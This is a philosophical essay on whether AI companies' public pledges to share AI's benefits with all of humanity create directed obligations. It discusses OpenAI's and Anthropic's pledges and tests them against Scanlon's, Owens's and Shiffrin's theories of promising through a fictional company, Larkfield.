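# Whether unilateral pledges to humanity create directed moral obligations

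## What AI developers have pledged, and what it means to owe something to someone

Several of the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly pledged that its benefits will reach everyone. A pledge is a public undertaking to act in a certain way, whether or not it is also a promise. These pledges are unilateral, meaning that nobody else bargains over them, signs them or replies to them. Philosophers have long asked how one person can come to owe something to another just by saying so, and a pledge to all of humanity is an unusual case for them. It is unclear whether the company then owes anything to anyone, so that breaking the pledge would wrong a member of the public.

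### The wording of the pledges

The best-known wording comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must put another's interests before their own. In the same clause, headed "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people do.

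In April 2026 OpenAI published a newer statement of principles, signed by its chief executive, without the fiduciary sentence. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" but expresses much of the rest as beliefs and desires, such as "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." A few lines are firmer. For instance, OpenAI "will resist" the technology's potential to consolidate power in the hands of the few. Desmarais (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* and found that the newer one also omits OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI's website still carried the full Charter in mid-August 2026, so the newer principles had not simply replaced the older ones (whether a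 developer may withdraw a pledge at all is a further question).

The mission itself has stayed in place. OpenAI (2026) repeated it in a public policy agenda in June, and the agenda was still online in late November. In the same month Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set out the goals of giving every individual on Earth a personal AGI and an opportunity to have a "meaningful share" in the prosperity that AI creates.

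Earlier versions of the mission described the beneficiary differently. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording from the OpenAI non-profit's annual tax returns. In 2016 the stated goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". OpenAI dropped "as a whole" in 2020. The 2024 return, which came out in November 2025 according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), contains only the sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The difference matters morally because humanity as a whole could gain while many people got nothing, whereas "all of humanity" can easily mean every person.

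Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, made a more concrete pledge on 18 October 2026. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announces a new fund, to which the company is committing 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and "might explore" large donations to non-profits or "direct distributions to specific populations". The company has therefore been fairly definite about the size of the stake but not about the recipients.

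Anthropic has also written in broader terms. According to *Public Benefit Report*, a page on its website, its charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and one of its five "pillars" is "AI’s benefits are shared by everyone". On another page, *Beneficial Deployments*, the company says it has "a responsibility" to help ensure that AI's advantages are broadly shared. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work".

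### Directed and undirected obligations

In Amodei's sentence, Anthropic owes *the public* an accounting, not a share of the benefits. The "responsibility" to see AI's advantages broadly shared is a responsibility for a result, and the company does not say to whom it owes that result.

In philosophy, a directed obligation is a duty that one party owes to a particular person or body, and breaching it wrongs that person or body. Whoever is owed the duty has a claim right, or claim for short, to its performance. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld treated the duty and the claim as the same relation, described from each party's side. Ana owes Ben a lift to the station if and only if Ben has a claim against Ana that she drive him there.

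An undirected obligation also binds an agent, but the agent owes it to no one in particular. Many people think, for example, that anyone with money to spare ought to give some of it to relieve poverty. On this view, Ana does wrong if she has money to spare and gives nothing. But no particular poor person can complain that she owed him the money, since she could have done her duty by giving it to somebody else.

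Promises are the standard example of how directed obligations arise. One party, the promisor, commits to another, the promisee, to do or not do something. *Promises* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes promissory obligations as peculiar because people take them on voluntarily and owe them only to the people they have promised, whereas everyone owes everyone the duty not to harm. The promisor also seems to create the obligation just by speaking. David Hume, in the eighteenth century, found this so mysterious that he compared it to transubstantiation.

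The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote in 1955 that a promisee gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in one specific matter. For Hart this is a special right, which arises from a transaction or relationship and belongs only to the parties to it. A pledge to all of humanity fits this account badly, because it makes everyone a party to a transaction in which almost no one took part.

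The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of promising into four families, which trace the obligation to a normative power, a social convention, the expectations that a promisor raises, or a joint commitment of the two parties. A normative power is the ability to change rights and duties by communicating the intention to change them. Joseph Raz, who developed Hart's idea, allowed that institutions as well as people can hold such powers, so on his view, at least, a company can be a promisor. He thought, though, that the value of these powers needs a somewhat different explanation when institutions hold them.

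### How to recognise a directed obligation

The holder of a claim can do certain things that other people cannot. Suppose Ana has promised Ben a lift, and a neighbour, Carl, knows about it. Ben can demand the lift as his due, while Carl can only urge Ana to keep her word. If Ana stays at home, Carl may think badly of her, but only Ben can complain that she wronged him. Ana owes Ben an apology, and perhaps the taxi fare. Ben can forgive her, and it would be odd for Carl to try. Ben, but not Carl, also has the power of release, which lets a promisee free the promisor from the obligation. If Ben rings Ana the night before and tells her not to bother, she does nothing wrong by staying at home.

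These are marks of a directed obligation, not a strict definition, because some can be missing. An infant has a claim to food and care but cannot demand them, so a guardian has to do so. Many philosophers also think that people cannot give up certain claims, such as the claim not to be a slave. But if nobody could demand performance, complain, accept an apology, forgive or grant release, either in person or through a representative, it is hard to see what it would mean for the duty to be owed to someone.

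Benefiting from a promise is not one of the marks of being owed something. If Ana promises Ben that she will drive his father to the station, the father gets the ride, but Ben is the promisee and, on the usual view, the person who can release her. Similarly, humanity might be only the beneficiary of a promise that an AI developer has made to somebody else, such as its donors or staff.

### Promises, predictions and intentions

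A promise also differs from a prediction and from a stated intention. If a company predicts that AI will make everyone richer and it does not, the company was mistaken, and perhaps careless or dishonest, but it has not broken its word. Plans do carry some weight, and Raz compared promises to decisions because both give a person reason to act and close off other options. But someone who has only announced a plan may change her mind, though perhaps she ought to warn anyone who is counting on it, whereas a promisor has given up that freedom in favour of someone else. Thomas Aquinas similarly thought, in the thirteenth century, that a promise starts from a purpose but that in promising a man binds himself to another.

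Much of what the developers have published looks more like intention than promise. "AI’s benefits are shared by everyone" states a goal in the present tense. Altman and Pachocki do speak of a "first commitment" to build AI in service of humanity, but they explain it as "we want to empower people broadly". Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, similarly told Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, that Anthropic's fund "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act now. But his contrast between intending and acting omits promises, which concern future conduct and still change what the speaker owes today.

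Even the fiduciary sentence in OpenAI's Charter can be read in more than one way. OpenAI describes a duty as though it already had one, and describing a duty, whether accurately or not, is different from taking one on. But the clause containing it begins with "We commit to", which in ordinary English is a way of giving one's word. A company that publishes those words under its own name cannot plausibly claim later that it wasn't making a commitment.

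Whether any of these texts contains a promise therefore depends on how we interpret it, and each text probably needs its own interpretation. We can examine the philosophical question without settling this, so from here on we assume, for argument's sake, that a company has used words that express an undertaking.

### One pledge and six people

Imagine a fictional AI company called Larkfield. Its board approves a declaration and publishes it in every major language: "We commit to share the benefits of our AI with all of humanity." The company means what it says, and ordinary readers take it to be giving its word. Years later its AI has made Larkfield enormously rich. It could easily share the proceeds, and it shares nothing. Among the people whom Larkfield addressed are these six:

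- **The reassured hearer** reads the declaration, believes it and worries less about her future as a result.
- **The disbeliever** reads the same words and takes them for advertising. She expects nothing from Larkfield and makes her plans accordingly.
- **The refuser** reads them and writes back that he wants no part of it.
- **The person who never hears** lives far from the news, and no word of the pledge reaches him in his lifetime.
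- **The infant** is a few weeks old on the day of the declaration and cannot understand a promise from anybody.
- **The unborn person** comes into the world thirty years later. On the day of the declaration there was no such person to address.

Larkfield withholds the same benefits from all six, so if it owes them different things, the difference must come from each person's relation to the pledge. The reassured hearer is the easiest case, because if she has no claim, it is hard to think of anyone who would. The disbeliever understood the declaration just as well but never relied on it, so any claim she has can't be based on trust.

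Real pledges cover infants too. In October 2026 Elon Musk promised to give one share of SpaceX "to every kid in America" in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Taken literally, that includes babies and, depending on the date of the gift, may include children not yet born when Musk spoke.

One possible answer is that each of the six has a claim, as does everyone else. On this view, Larkfield has wronged billions of people, including many who never knew about its pledge. It has also wronged the refuser, unless his letter released the company. Another possible answer is that the claim belongs to humanity as a body. Larkfield's breach would then wrong humanity, much as a debtor can wrong a club without wronging each member. Someone would have to explain who may insist on humanity's behalf that Larkfield keep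 the pledge, or release it from the pledge.

Another possibility is that only some of the six have claims. The reassured hearer would presumably be one of them, but it is hard to say who else would be, and why. Or perhaps nobody has a claim. Larkfield would still have reasons to share what it said it would share, because sharing it would do good and because the company gave its word in public. It might even have an undirected obligation to share it. If it didn't, its critics could rightly call it faithless, but none of them could say that Larkfield had wronged her in particular, and no one would be in a position to forgive the company if it came to regret what it had done.

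## Scanlon's principle of fidelity and the duty not to disappoint assurance

The reassured hearer believed Larkfield's declaration and worried less about her future because of it. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that a promise binds because it gives someone in her position, the promisee, assurance that she wants. His book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known version of this assurance view. In Scanlon's sense, Ben has assurance of a lift to the station if he can be reasonably certain that Ana will drive him unless he agrees otherwise.

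Scanlon's main example is the case of the guilty secret. As Shiffrin retells it in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism* (2007), Harold gets his friend Hedda to promise not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing incident in his past. He would act the same without her promise, but she would still wrong him by telling. Scanlon concludes that a promisee can have a claim without having changed any plans in reliance on the promise. This matters for pledges to humanity because most people who hear an AI company pledge to share its benefits can do little differently as a result.

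### Principle F

Scanlon calls his rule the principle of fidelity, or Principle F. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, quotes its standard wording, which has six conditions. Applied to Ana and Ben, they are:

1. Ana voluntarily and intentionally leads Ben to expect that she will drive him, unless he consents to her not doing so.
2. She knows that Ben wants assurance of this.
3. She is trying to give him that assurance, and has good reason to think she has succeeded.
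4. Ben knows that she has these beliefs and intentions.
5. Ana means him to know this, and knows that he does.
6. Ben knows that, too.

If all six conditions hold, Ana must drive Ben unless he consents to her not driving him or she has a special justification. Scanlon's list of justifications includes emergencies, threats and cases where the promised act would be immoral.

Scanlon defends Principle F with contractualism, his general theory of right and wrong, which holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. We decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle by comparing the burdens it would place on some people with the burdens others would bear without it. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, applies this comparison to a mother who makes her son promise to look after his younger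 brother on a trip abroad. She would like to stop worrying, but above all she wants somebody to look after the boy. A rule that let people break their word when it suited them would deprive her of something important. Her son's reasons for wanting such a rule are much weaker, since he can keep his freedom by adding that he may change his mind. So the mother could reasonably reject the permissive rule, and her son could not reasonably reject Principle F.

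Larkfield could have added a similar sentence to its declaration, and doing so would have been no harder with a billion readers than with one. Keeping the pledge is more burdensome when more people have claims, but Larkfield chose how many people to address.

An obligation under Principle F also appears to be directed. Van Roojen, in *Scanlon’s Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, compares the principle with the rival view that breaking a promise is wrong because it abuses a useful social practice. If that were the whole explanation, Carl and everyone else who upholds the practice would have as much right to an apology as Ben. Principle F instead concerns what Ana did to Ben's expectations, and when she fails to turn up, it is his interests that she has ignored. According to Lewinsohn, however, Margaret Gilbert denies that the six conditions produce a directed obligation,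 though she leaves open that they produce an undirected one. Her doubt is serious, because a duty can be about Ben's expectations without giving him the standing to demand the lift. If she is right, Principle F doesn't give even the reassured hearer a claim.

### How the six people fare

Suppose that Gilbert is wrong, and that Larkfield published its declaration in order to assure its readers. The remaining conditions depend on the person.

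| | Expects a share because of the declaration? | Wants assurance of it? | Knows what Larkfield is trying to do? | Claim under Principle F? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassured hearer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Larkfield knows enough about her |
| Disbeliever | No | Perhaps | Probably | No |
| Refuser | Perhaps | No | Yes | No |
| Person who never hears | No | Perhaps | No | No |
| Infant | No | No | No | Not yet |
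| Unborn person | No | No | No | Not yet |

The refuser may well believe that Larkfield will share its wealth. But he doesn't want the assurance, so Larkfield cannot know that he wants it. Even if Larkfield had acquired an obligation to him, his letter would count as consent to Larkfield not fulfilling it.

The infant's mother might read the declaration and worry less about her child's future. She would then have a claim that Larkfield benefit the child, just as the mother in Thomsen's example has a claim that one son look after the other. The infant would be the beneficiary but would not hold the claim.

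But Principle F does not require the expectation to arise on the day the company speaks, so an infant could form it later. If Larkfield leaves the declaration on its website, the person who was unborn at the time may read it at twenty and believe it. The company could then owe her something that it did not owe her at birth. Under Principle F, it would still owe nothing to the person who never hears of the declaration, however long the text stays online.

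### Knowing what strangers want

Larkfield doesn't know that the reassured hearer exists, so it is doubtful whether Larkfield knows that she wants assurance. Scanlon states his principle for one speaker and one hearer, but a pledge to humanity has billions of possible hearers.

A speaker doesn't always need to know her hearers individually. A climber might leave a note in a mountain hut: "If you are stranded here, I will be back tomorrow with food." She doesn't know who will find it, but she knows that anyone stranded there would want to be sure of the food. If a stranded walker reads the note, believes it and waits, he seems to have as good a claim on her as if she had spoken to him.

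Larkfield's readers are more varied. Some want assurance, some don't care, and the refuser objects. Larkfield can say at most that any particular reader probably wants assurance. If knowledge requires more than that, Larkfield doesn't know that any particular reader wants it, and Principle F gives nobody a claim. The requirement that Larkfield know each reader has understood what it is trying to do raises the same difficulty.

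It would be odd, though, for a company to escape its obligations by having too large an audience. Requiring the speaker to know what the hearer wants protects people from being held to casual remarks that turn out to matter to somebody. Larkfield asked the whole world to trust it, so it doesn't need that protection. A defender of Scanlon could reasonably weaken the requirement, so that a speaker need only have good reason to think many of those she addresses want assurance. Larkfield would then have an obligation to every reader who wanted assurance and believed the declaration. There could be hundreds of millions of them, and Larkfield would need the consent of each one to be fully released.

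What Larkfield would owe them is less clear. Principle F requires a speaker to do only what she intentionally led the hearer to expect, and "share the benefits" might lead one reader to expect money and another to expect free software. A speaker can also offer less than full assurance. In one of Lewinsohn's examples, someone refuses to promise to keep a secret but says he will probably keep it. Anthropic's statement that its fund "might explore" direct distributions is similar, because it assures readers of very little. Van Roojen thinks that Principle F should cover hearers who are only fairly confident that the speaker will perform, and that the speaker's reason to perform may be weaker in their case.

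### Reassurance without a promise

Principle F applies to more than promises. According to van Roojen, promising is special because the promisor gets the promisee to believe her by showing that she knows it would be wrong to let him down. Someone who gives assurance in another way can still satisfy all six conditions. Ordinary remarks about one's plans usually don't. A man who mentions on leaving the house that he is going to the hardware store is free to go somewhere else, because nobody was hoping for assurance about it. But an AI company that describes its good intentions to a worried public is probably trying to reassure people. On van Roojen's reading, it could acquire an obligation this way even if it had carefully avoided promising anything.

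Lewinsohn thinks this is too demanding. He imagines Jacob, a high-school senior whose father is afraid he will enlist in a war. Jacob reassures him by listing his reasons for staying at home: he opposes the war, he has shin splints, and he has fallen in love and plans to go to college with his girlfriend. Later the relationship ends, he changes his mind about the war, and he decides to enlist. Jacob gave his father assurance that his father wanted, and both knew it. But he never gave his word, and Lewinsohn thinks he does not owe it to his father to stay at home.

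A defender of Scanlon might argue that Jacob's case doesn't meet the first condition of Principle F, which includes the words "unless he consents." A promise to give Ben a lift lets Ben release the promiser, whereas Jacob said nothing about his father's consent. Lewinsohn complains that two earlier critics of the principle, Nicholas Southwood and Daniel Friedrich, overlooked this clause. But he doubts that it helps if it means only that either Jacob will stay at home or his father will consent to his going. Jacob gave his father the stronger assurance that he would stay at home, and it would be strange if giving more assurance than required let him escape an obligation.

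Many corporate statements resemble Jacob's speech. A company that explains why sharing its wealth would suit its mission and its investors has given reasons to expect it to share, and those reasons may change. Jacob does seem to owe his father a warning before he enlists, and Scanlon has weaker principles that cover such duties.

### Warnings and compensation

The principle of due care requires people to take care not to raise reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, when they have good reason to think that others would lose significantly by relying on them. The principle of loss prevention requires anyone who has raised such an expectation, whether intentionally or carelessly, to take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. According to *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, these two principles allow a person to give a warning or make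 up the loss, but Principle F requires her to do what she led the other to expect.

Encarnacion (2016), in *Contract, From Promise to Commodity*, illustrates due care with a story about a concert. Phil tells Gustavo that he intends to go, knowing that Gustavo will buy a ticket only if Phil is going. Phil means it, but he knows that any passing whim could change his mind, and he doesn't mention this. On the night of the concert, he stays home to watch cartoons. Encarnacion thinks that Phil was careless when he spoke, and that a warning would have left Gustavo with no complaint. Similarly, if Larkfield's directors knew that they would drop the pledge as soon as investors objected, they should have said so in the declaration.

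Suppose three people relied on Larkfield. A donor gave it £1 million, an engineer worked there for half her usual pay, and a minister shelved a bill to tax AI profits and distribute the money to the public. Larkfield could satisfy the principle of loss prevention by warning the donor before she gave, or by returning her money. An early warning would also have protected the engineer, but after ten years the company would owe her something like the pay she gave up. If the donor and the engineer also meet the conditions of Principle F, however, neither a warning nor a refund is enough unless they agree to it.

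The minister's case is harder because she loses little herself. The loss falls on those who would have received the tax money, including the disbeliever and the infant, none of whom relied on Larkfield. Perhaps the minister relied on their behalf, so that their loss counts. A warning would then be enough if parliament still had time to pass the bill. If Larkfield had meanwhile become too powerful to tax, only adequate compensation would be enough, and that might cost about as much as keeping the pledge.

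These principles give no claim to someone whom the declaration merely comforted. She sacrificed nothing because of it, so any claim she has must come from Principle F.

### The circularity objection

Critics have long objected that theories like Scanlon's are circular. When Ana says "I promise to drive you", Principle F obligates her only if Ben comes to expect the lift. But her promise is supposed to give Ben a reason to expect the lift by obligating her, so he cannot reasonably expect it until the obligation already exists. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace developed this objection in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003).

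Scanlon had already offered an answer. It would be wrong for Ana to try to convince Ben that she intends to drive him if she doesn't. If Ben thinks Ana takes this seriously, he can infer that she does intend to drive him, and therefore that she probably will. This gives him enough assurance for Principle F to apply, and Ana's new obligation then makes him even more confident. Kolodny and Wallace reply that Ana could sincerely intend to drive Ben and then change her mind on a whim. In their view, Ben's initial confidence has to come from an existing social practice of keeping promises.

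Encarnacion uses the concert story against them. Due care required Phil to reveal how weak his intention was, so when a conscientious person states an intention without such a warning, her listener can assume it is fairly firm. Van Roojen adds that Ben's initial reason can be weak. He recalls moving to Nebraska before mobile phones were cheap, when he and his companion Jennifer were driving separate vehicles and lost each other on the road. Each called his parents' house, expecting the other to do the same. Each expectation made sense only because the other did, but neither was irrational. Ana and Ben can reason similarly, since both can see that a little confidence on Ben's part would give Ana a further reason to come.

 

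This reasoning seems sound for two people who trust each other's conscience. It works less well for a company, because it starts from the hearer's belief that the speaker cares about not misleading people. A reader who doubts that Larkfield cares has no initial confidence for Principle F to build on. Kolodny and Wallace's solution is also difficult to apply here, because companies have no practice of keeping pledges to humanity comparable to people's old and familiar practice of keeping promises to one another.

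### Promisors whom nobody believes

Scanlon raises the case of the Profligate Pal, who has often borrowed money from a friend and never repaid it. The Pal begs for another loan and promises to pay it back, and the friend gives him the money without expecting to see it again. Because the Pal has not led his friend to expect repayment, Principle F does not require him to repay, even if he later wins the lottery. Scanlon accepts this result, saying that the Pal may owe a debt of gratitude but received "a gift, tactfully described as a loan".

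Shiffrin thinks that the Pal's promise binds him. She imagines a lender who takes the Pal to be sincere but hopeless, and who tells him plainly that this is a deal and not charity. Gratitude explains little here, and people don't normally show gratitude by returning a gift. In Shiffrin's extension of the guilty secret case, Hedda's promise still binds her even if Harold is so anxious that he thinks she is almost certain to gossip, and tells her so. Shiffrin adds that if a duty of gratitude or kindness could explain away these promises, it could explain away many that Scanlon accepts, since people often have other moral reasons to do what they promise.

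Southwood and Friedrich describe Daisy, whose unreliable father promises to come to her soccer game. She doesn't believe him, and he goes drinking instead. Encarnacion thinks Scanlon could answer this case by pointing to a father's standing duty to support his child. He considers his own case, the Incurable Pessimist, more difficult. The Pessimist cannot believe that anyone will keep a promise, however reliable they are, so on Scanlon's view nobody can make him a binding promise. Most of the people who make him promises have no special relationship with him, so often no other duty requires them to do what they promised.

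The disbeliever is in much the same position. She is not Larkfield's friend, child or creditor. The company may have a general duty to do good with its money, but that duty is undirected, so she has no claim.

It follows that the less people trust an AI developer, the less it owes them. A company that has broken two pledges will convince fewer people with its third, so it will have fewer obligations under it. David Hume wrote that a promise-breaker faces "the penalty of never being trusted again" (quoted in *Promises and Trust*, Friedrich and Southwood 2011). On Scanlon's view, this penalty also benefits the promise-breaker, because someone whom nobody trusts can't acquire promissory obligations. The view also has the strange implication that critics can reduce what a company owes. A journalist who persuades a million readers that Larkfield's declaration is worthless prevents them from acquiring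 claims against it, even if she is wrong about the company.

Scanlon's defenders can say that losing the ability to bind oneself is a real disadvantage, especially for a company that wants regulators to accept its word. But honest promisors can lose this ability too. Encarnacion describes a punctual plumber whose neighbours distrust him because of false rumours, and who therefore can't make them a binding promise to arrive at noon. Shiffrin points out that a reformed promise-breaker could not show her reform by making and keeping promises. New managers trying to restore a company's reputation would face the same obstacle.

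Encarnacion therefore revises Principle F so that trying to give assurance is enough. Roughly, Ana must be trying to assure Ben, she must have good reason to think that he knows this, and she must intend him to know it and know that he does. Ben does not have to believe that she will come, or even want her to. An insincere promisor is bound too, since she is also trying to be believed.

This revision would probably give the disbeliever a claim. She takes the declaration for advertising, but advertisers also try to win people's confidence, and she can see that Larkfield is trying to win hers. If she thought the company was joking, or was not giving its word at all, she would have no claim. The refuser would also have a claim, though his letter would waive it. The person who never hears, the infant and the unborn person would still have none on the day of the declaration, because Larkfield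 has not made its intention known to them. The company would also still have to know that people it has never met understood what it was doing.

The revision also weakens the original reason for the principle. Scanlon argued that people could reasonably reject a permissive rule because they have so much to gain from assurance, but the disbeliever never gets any. Encarnacion replies that assurance can be the main purpose of promises even if some promises don't provide it, just as cutting is the main purpose of knives even though some knives are blunt. He also argues that even the Pessimist has good reason to value promises, because they entitle him to demand performance and to seek compensation if he doesn't get it. That plausibly explains what the disbeliever would want from Larkfield, but it is a reason to want authority over the company, which she could have without any confidence in what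 it will do.

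## Owens and Shiffrin on promises as a transfer of authority

The disbeliever expects nothing from Larkfield, but she might still want to be able to insist on her share. On the authority view, a promise lets her do so. A promise binds because it gives the promisee authority over what the promisor must do, whether or not she believes he will do it.

The idea that a promise transfers authority goes back at least to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, and its best-known modern form is Hart's account of the promisee's temporary authority. If Ana promises Ben a lift, his authority covers only the lift, so he can't also tell her to stop at the shops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart thought promises had seemed mysterious because philosophers had not seen how closely rights are connected with the distribution of freedom of choice. If Ben's right is a say over what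 Ana does, it is less strange that she can create it by giving up some of her own say. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, compares the promisee to someone who holds the only key to a lock, but doesn't think every directed obligation is like this.

Hart's account does not explain why Ana has this power, given that she can't give Ben authority over Carl just by saying so. Raz held that people have a normative power only if it is valuable for them to have it. Defenders of the authority view therefore need to explain why it is valuable to be able to hand over authority, and the philosophers David Owens and Seana Shiffrin have given different answers.

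### Owens on the interest in authority

Scanlon, like Hume, assumes that people want promises because they want to know what others will do. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, calls this an information interest and argues that it can't explain promises by itself. He thinks people also have an authority interest. They often want the right to decide what another person does, and they want it for its own sake.

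Owens's main example is a lift home. Suppose Ben asks Ana to drive him from the office. She gladly says that she intends to, but she won't promise. She has no doubts about the plan, but she doesn't want to be in Ben's power and would rather decide for herself if something comes up. Ben may sensibly not press her, because he knows that she might resent a promise enough to break it over some minor obstacle. So if he only wants to be sure of getting home, he is better off without one. A promise would let Ben, rather than Ana, decide whether she has to drive him. He could hold her to it for a good reason or a bad one, even if he was unfit and the walk would help him.

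Owens supports this by comparing promises with predictions. Suppose Ben will enjoy a party only if Ana stays away. She tells him that she would love to go, but her doctor says the side effects of a vaccine will keep her in bed for two days. That is better information than a statement of her intentions, which might change. But if the doctor is wrong and she feels fine, she may go to the party, perhaps after warning Ben. If she had promised to stay away, a warning would not be enough. This difference is hard to explain if promises bind only because people need accurate information.

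Hume thought that people need promises because they can't rely on each other's generosity. Owens imagines people who can. They give proper weight to one another's interests and return favours without being asked, so they can coordinate their plans simply by announcing them. Owens thinks that promises would still have a point among such people, because one person might want the authority to decide what another does.

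Owens developed the view in his 2012 book, *Shaping the Normative Landscape*. In a review of the book, Taylor (2013) explains that the authority interest is an interest in having the breach count as a wrong if the promisee says so, not an interest in the promisor's keeping the promise. This allows for what Owens calls a bare wronging, an act that wrongs someone, though not because it goes against any human interest. Suppose the friend who lent money to Scanlon's Profligate Pal never expected to get it back and doesn't need it. On Owens's view, the Pal still wrongs him by not repaying it.

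Larkfield did not wrong each person by keeping the money before the declaration, though most of them could have used it then too. So even if the breach seems to go against their interests, the pledge must explain why keeping the money now wrongs them. On Owens's view, it does so by giving them authority.

### Meaning to hand over authority

Owens thinks Ana can give this authority only on purpose, because it is hers to give. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Owens (2016) writes that a promisor creates an obligation by communicating the intention of hereby undertaking it. He borrows a case from Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man goes through a wedding ceremony with an old flame, thinking it is a rehearsal for his marriage to someone else the next day. The man has acted as if he were binding himself, but Owens thinks he is still free to marry the woman he meant to marry.

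This requirement could give a company a loophole. Larkfield's directors might say later that they approved the declaration as publicity and never meant to bind the company. Shiffrin's condition is harder to escape, because she thinks it can be enough to act in a way that people would reasonably take as communicating a commitment. Her version seems better suited to organisations, whose intentions the public can judge only by what they publish. In any case, we have assumed that Larkfield means what it says.

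The authority view is more lenient than Principle F towards companies that only describe their plans. Owens discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's case of a man who sells a house and tells the buyer that he intends to build his own home on the empty lot next door. Years later, the man sells the lot to someone who builds a gas station. Owens thinks the man need not have wronged the buyer if he was sincere and reasonable when he stated his intention, and promised nothing. The same would go for Lewinsohn's Jacob, who reassured his father and later enlisted.

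People with power have reason to prefer this kind of reassurance. Owens cites the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who observed that "great men" gladly express benevolent intentions to their social inferiors but avoid making them promises, which would let the inferiors require things of them. OpenAI's 2026 principles are mostly statements of intention rather than promises, so they give the public little authority over the company.

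A promisor must also have the authority it hands over. A promise to kill someone gives the promisee no right to the killing, because the promisor had no right to do it. Similarly, a board that isn't allowed to give away its shareholders' money can't give the public authority over it. This is one reason it matters that Anthropic made its pledge of shares subject to stockholder approval. But if Larkfield's board did have the power, it could not cancel the pledge by pointing to an earlier promise of the same profits to investors. Owens thinks both promises could be valid, in which case the company would have conflicting obligations.

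### What a member of the public could do with her authority

The reassured hearer can write to Larkfield to demand her share, but the company can throw her letter away. Owens would say that she has still gained something, because he distinguishes authority from control. A smoker who knows he won't manage to quit still wants the decision to be his. In the same way, Ben can value his authority over Ana even if he doubts that she will do as he says. The hearer has authority in the sense that Larkfield must share with her unless she lets it off, even if the company never reads her letter.

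The value of this authority to the hearer is less clear. Owens says that people often welcome promises as a sign of respect for their ability to decide things that matter to them. He leaves open whether promises could still serve this purpose if promisors rarely kept them, but suggests that the prospect of regret and apology might be enough. Larkfield may offer neither, in which case the hearer would have a real grievance but very little else.

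She also shares her position with some eight billion people. This hardly matters if Larkfield pledged a separate share to each person, because she can insist on her share or let the company keep it, whatever the others decide about theirs. It is as though Ana had promised lifts to forty people on forty different evenings.

Other pledges can't be divided in this way. OpenAI, for example, can't keep its Charter's commitment on concentrated power to one person and break it to her neighbour. If everyone separately had authority over the pledge, any one person could hold the company to it, even if everyone else were willing to release the company, but no one could release it alone. Ben can decide by himself whether Ana must drive him, while a member of the public's decision settles whether the company is bound only if everyone else has already agreed to release it. This kind of authority serves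 an interest in deciding poorly. It still has some value, since people value the right to vote even though one vote rarely settles an election.

So in practice, Larkfield could never obtain a full release. Owens finds promises without the possibility of release puzzling. He imagines a smoker who asks the only tobacconist in town to promise never to sell him cigarettes, whatever he says later. If she eventually gives in to his demands, Owens thinks most of us would find it hard to say whether she had wronged him. Shiffrin is similarly unsure about a parent who commits to setting up a trust for a child even if the child later tries to waive it, and suggests that this may be a vow and not a promise. Larkfield's case is less extreme, because each person could still give up her own claim.

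### Shiffrin on consent and friendship

Shiffrin holds that when Ana makes Ben a promise, she transfers to him her right to act otherwise. If she breaks it by staying at home, she does something she no longer has a right to do. Shiffrin defends this view by arguing that people could not live well together without the power to make such transfers. In *Does a Promise Transfer a Right?*, Owens (2024) argues that even the best transfer theories can't answer a difficulty that Hume raised, and he offers the authority interest as a replacement.

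Shiffrin starts with consent. When a patient lets a doctor examine her, or a tenant lets a worker into her flat, her consent makes permissible what would otherwise be an assault or a trespass. It also obliges her not to complain afterwards about what she allowed. Few people find this mysterious. Shiffrin thinks the reason is that any plausible kind of autonomy includes the power to consent. A person who had complete control over her own body and home but could not let anyone else touch her or come in would be hopelessly isolated, and no dentist could treat her.

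Consent mainly gives someone a permission, which the person who gave it can often withdraw, whereas a promise mainly creates an obligation and commits the promisor for the future. But in both cases people change what they may do to one another just by expressing their will, so Shiffrin gives a parallel argument for promises. She argues that an autonomous life requires the opportunity to have morally good relationships, and that those relationships require the power to make binding promises. She concludes that autonomous people must have this power and that they don't get it from a social convention that happens to exist.

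The second step needs the most defence. Shiffrin imagines two friends, whom we can call Maya and Tom, considering doing something important together, such as moving to the same city. Maya wants to go only if Tom goes. Tom is inclined to go but has other attractive options, and he may later learn something that changes his mind. Suppose neither can make promises. If Maya starts preparing, she risks much more than he does. She could offer him favours to make the move more attractive, threaten to withdraw help she normally gives him, or keep arguing. Any of these could damage the friendship, and the favours could become exploitative.

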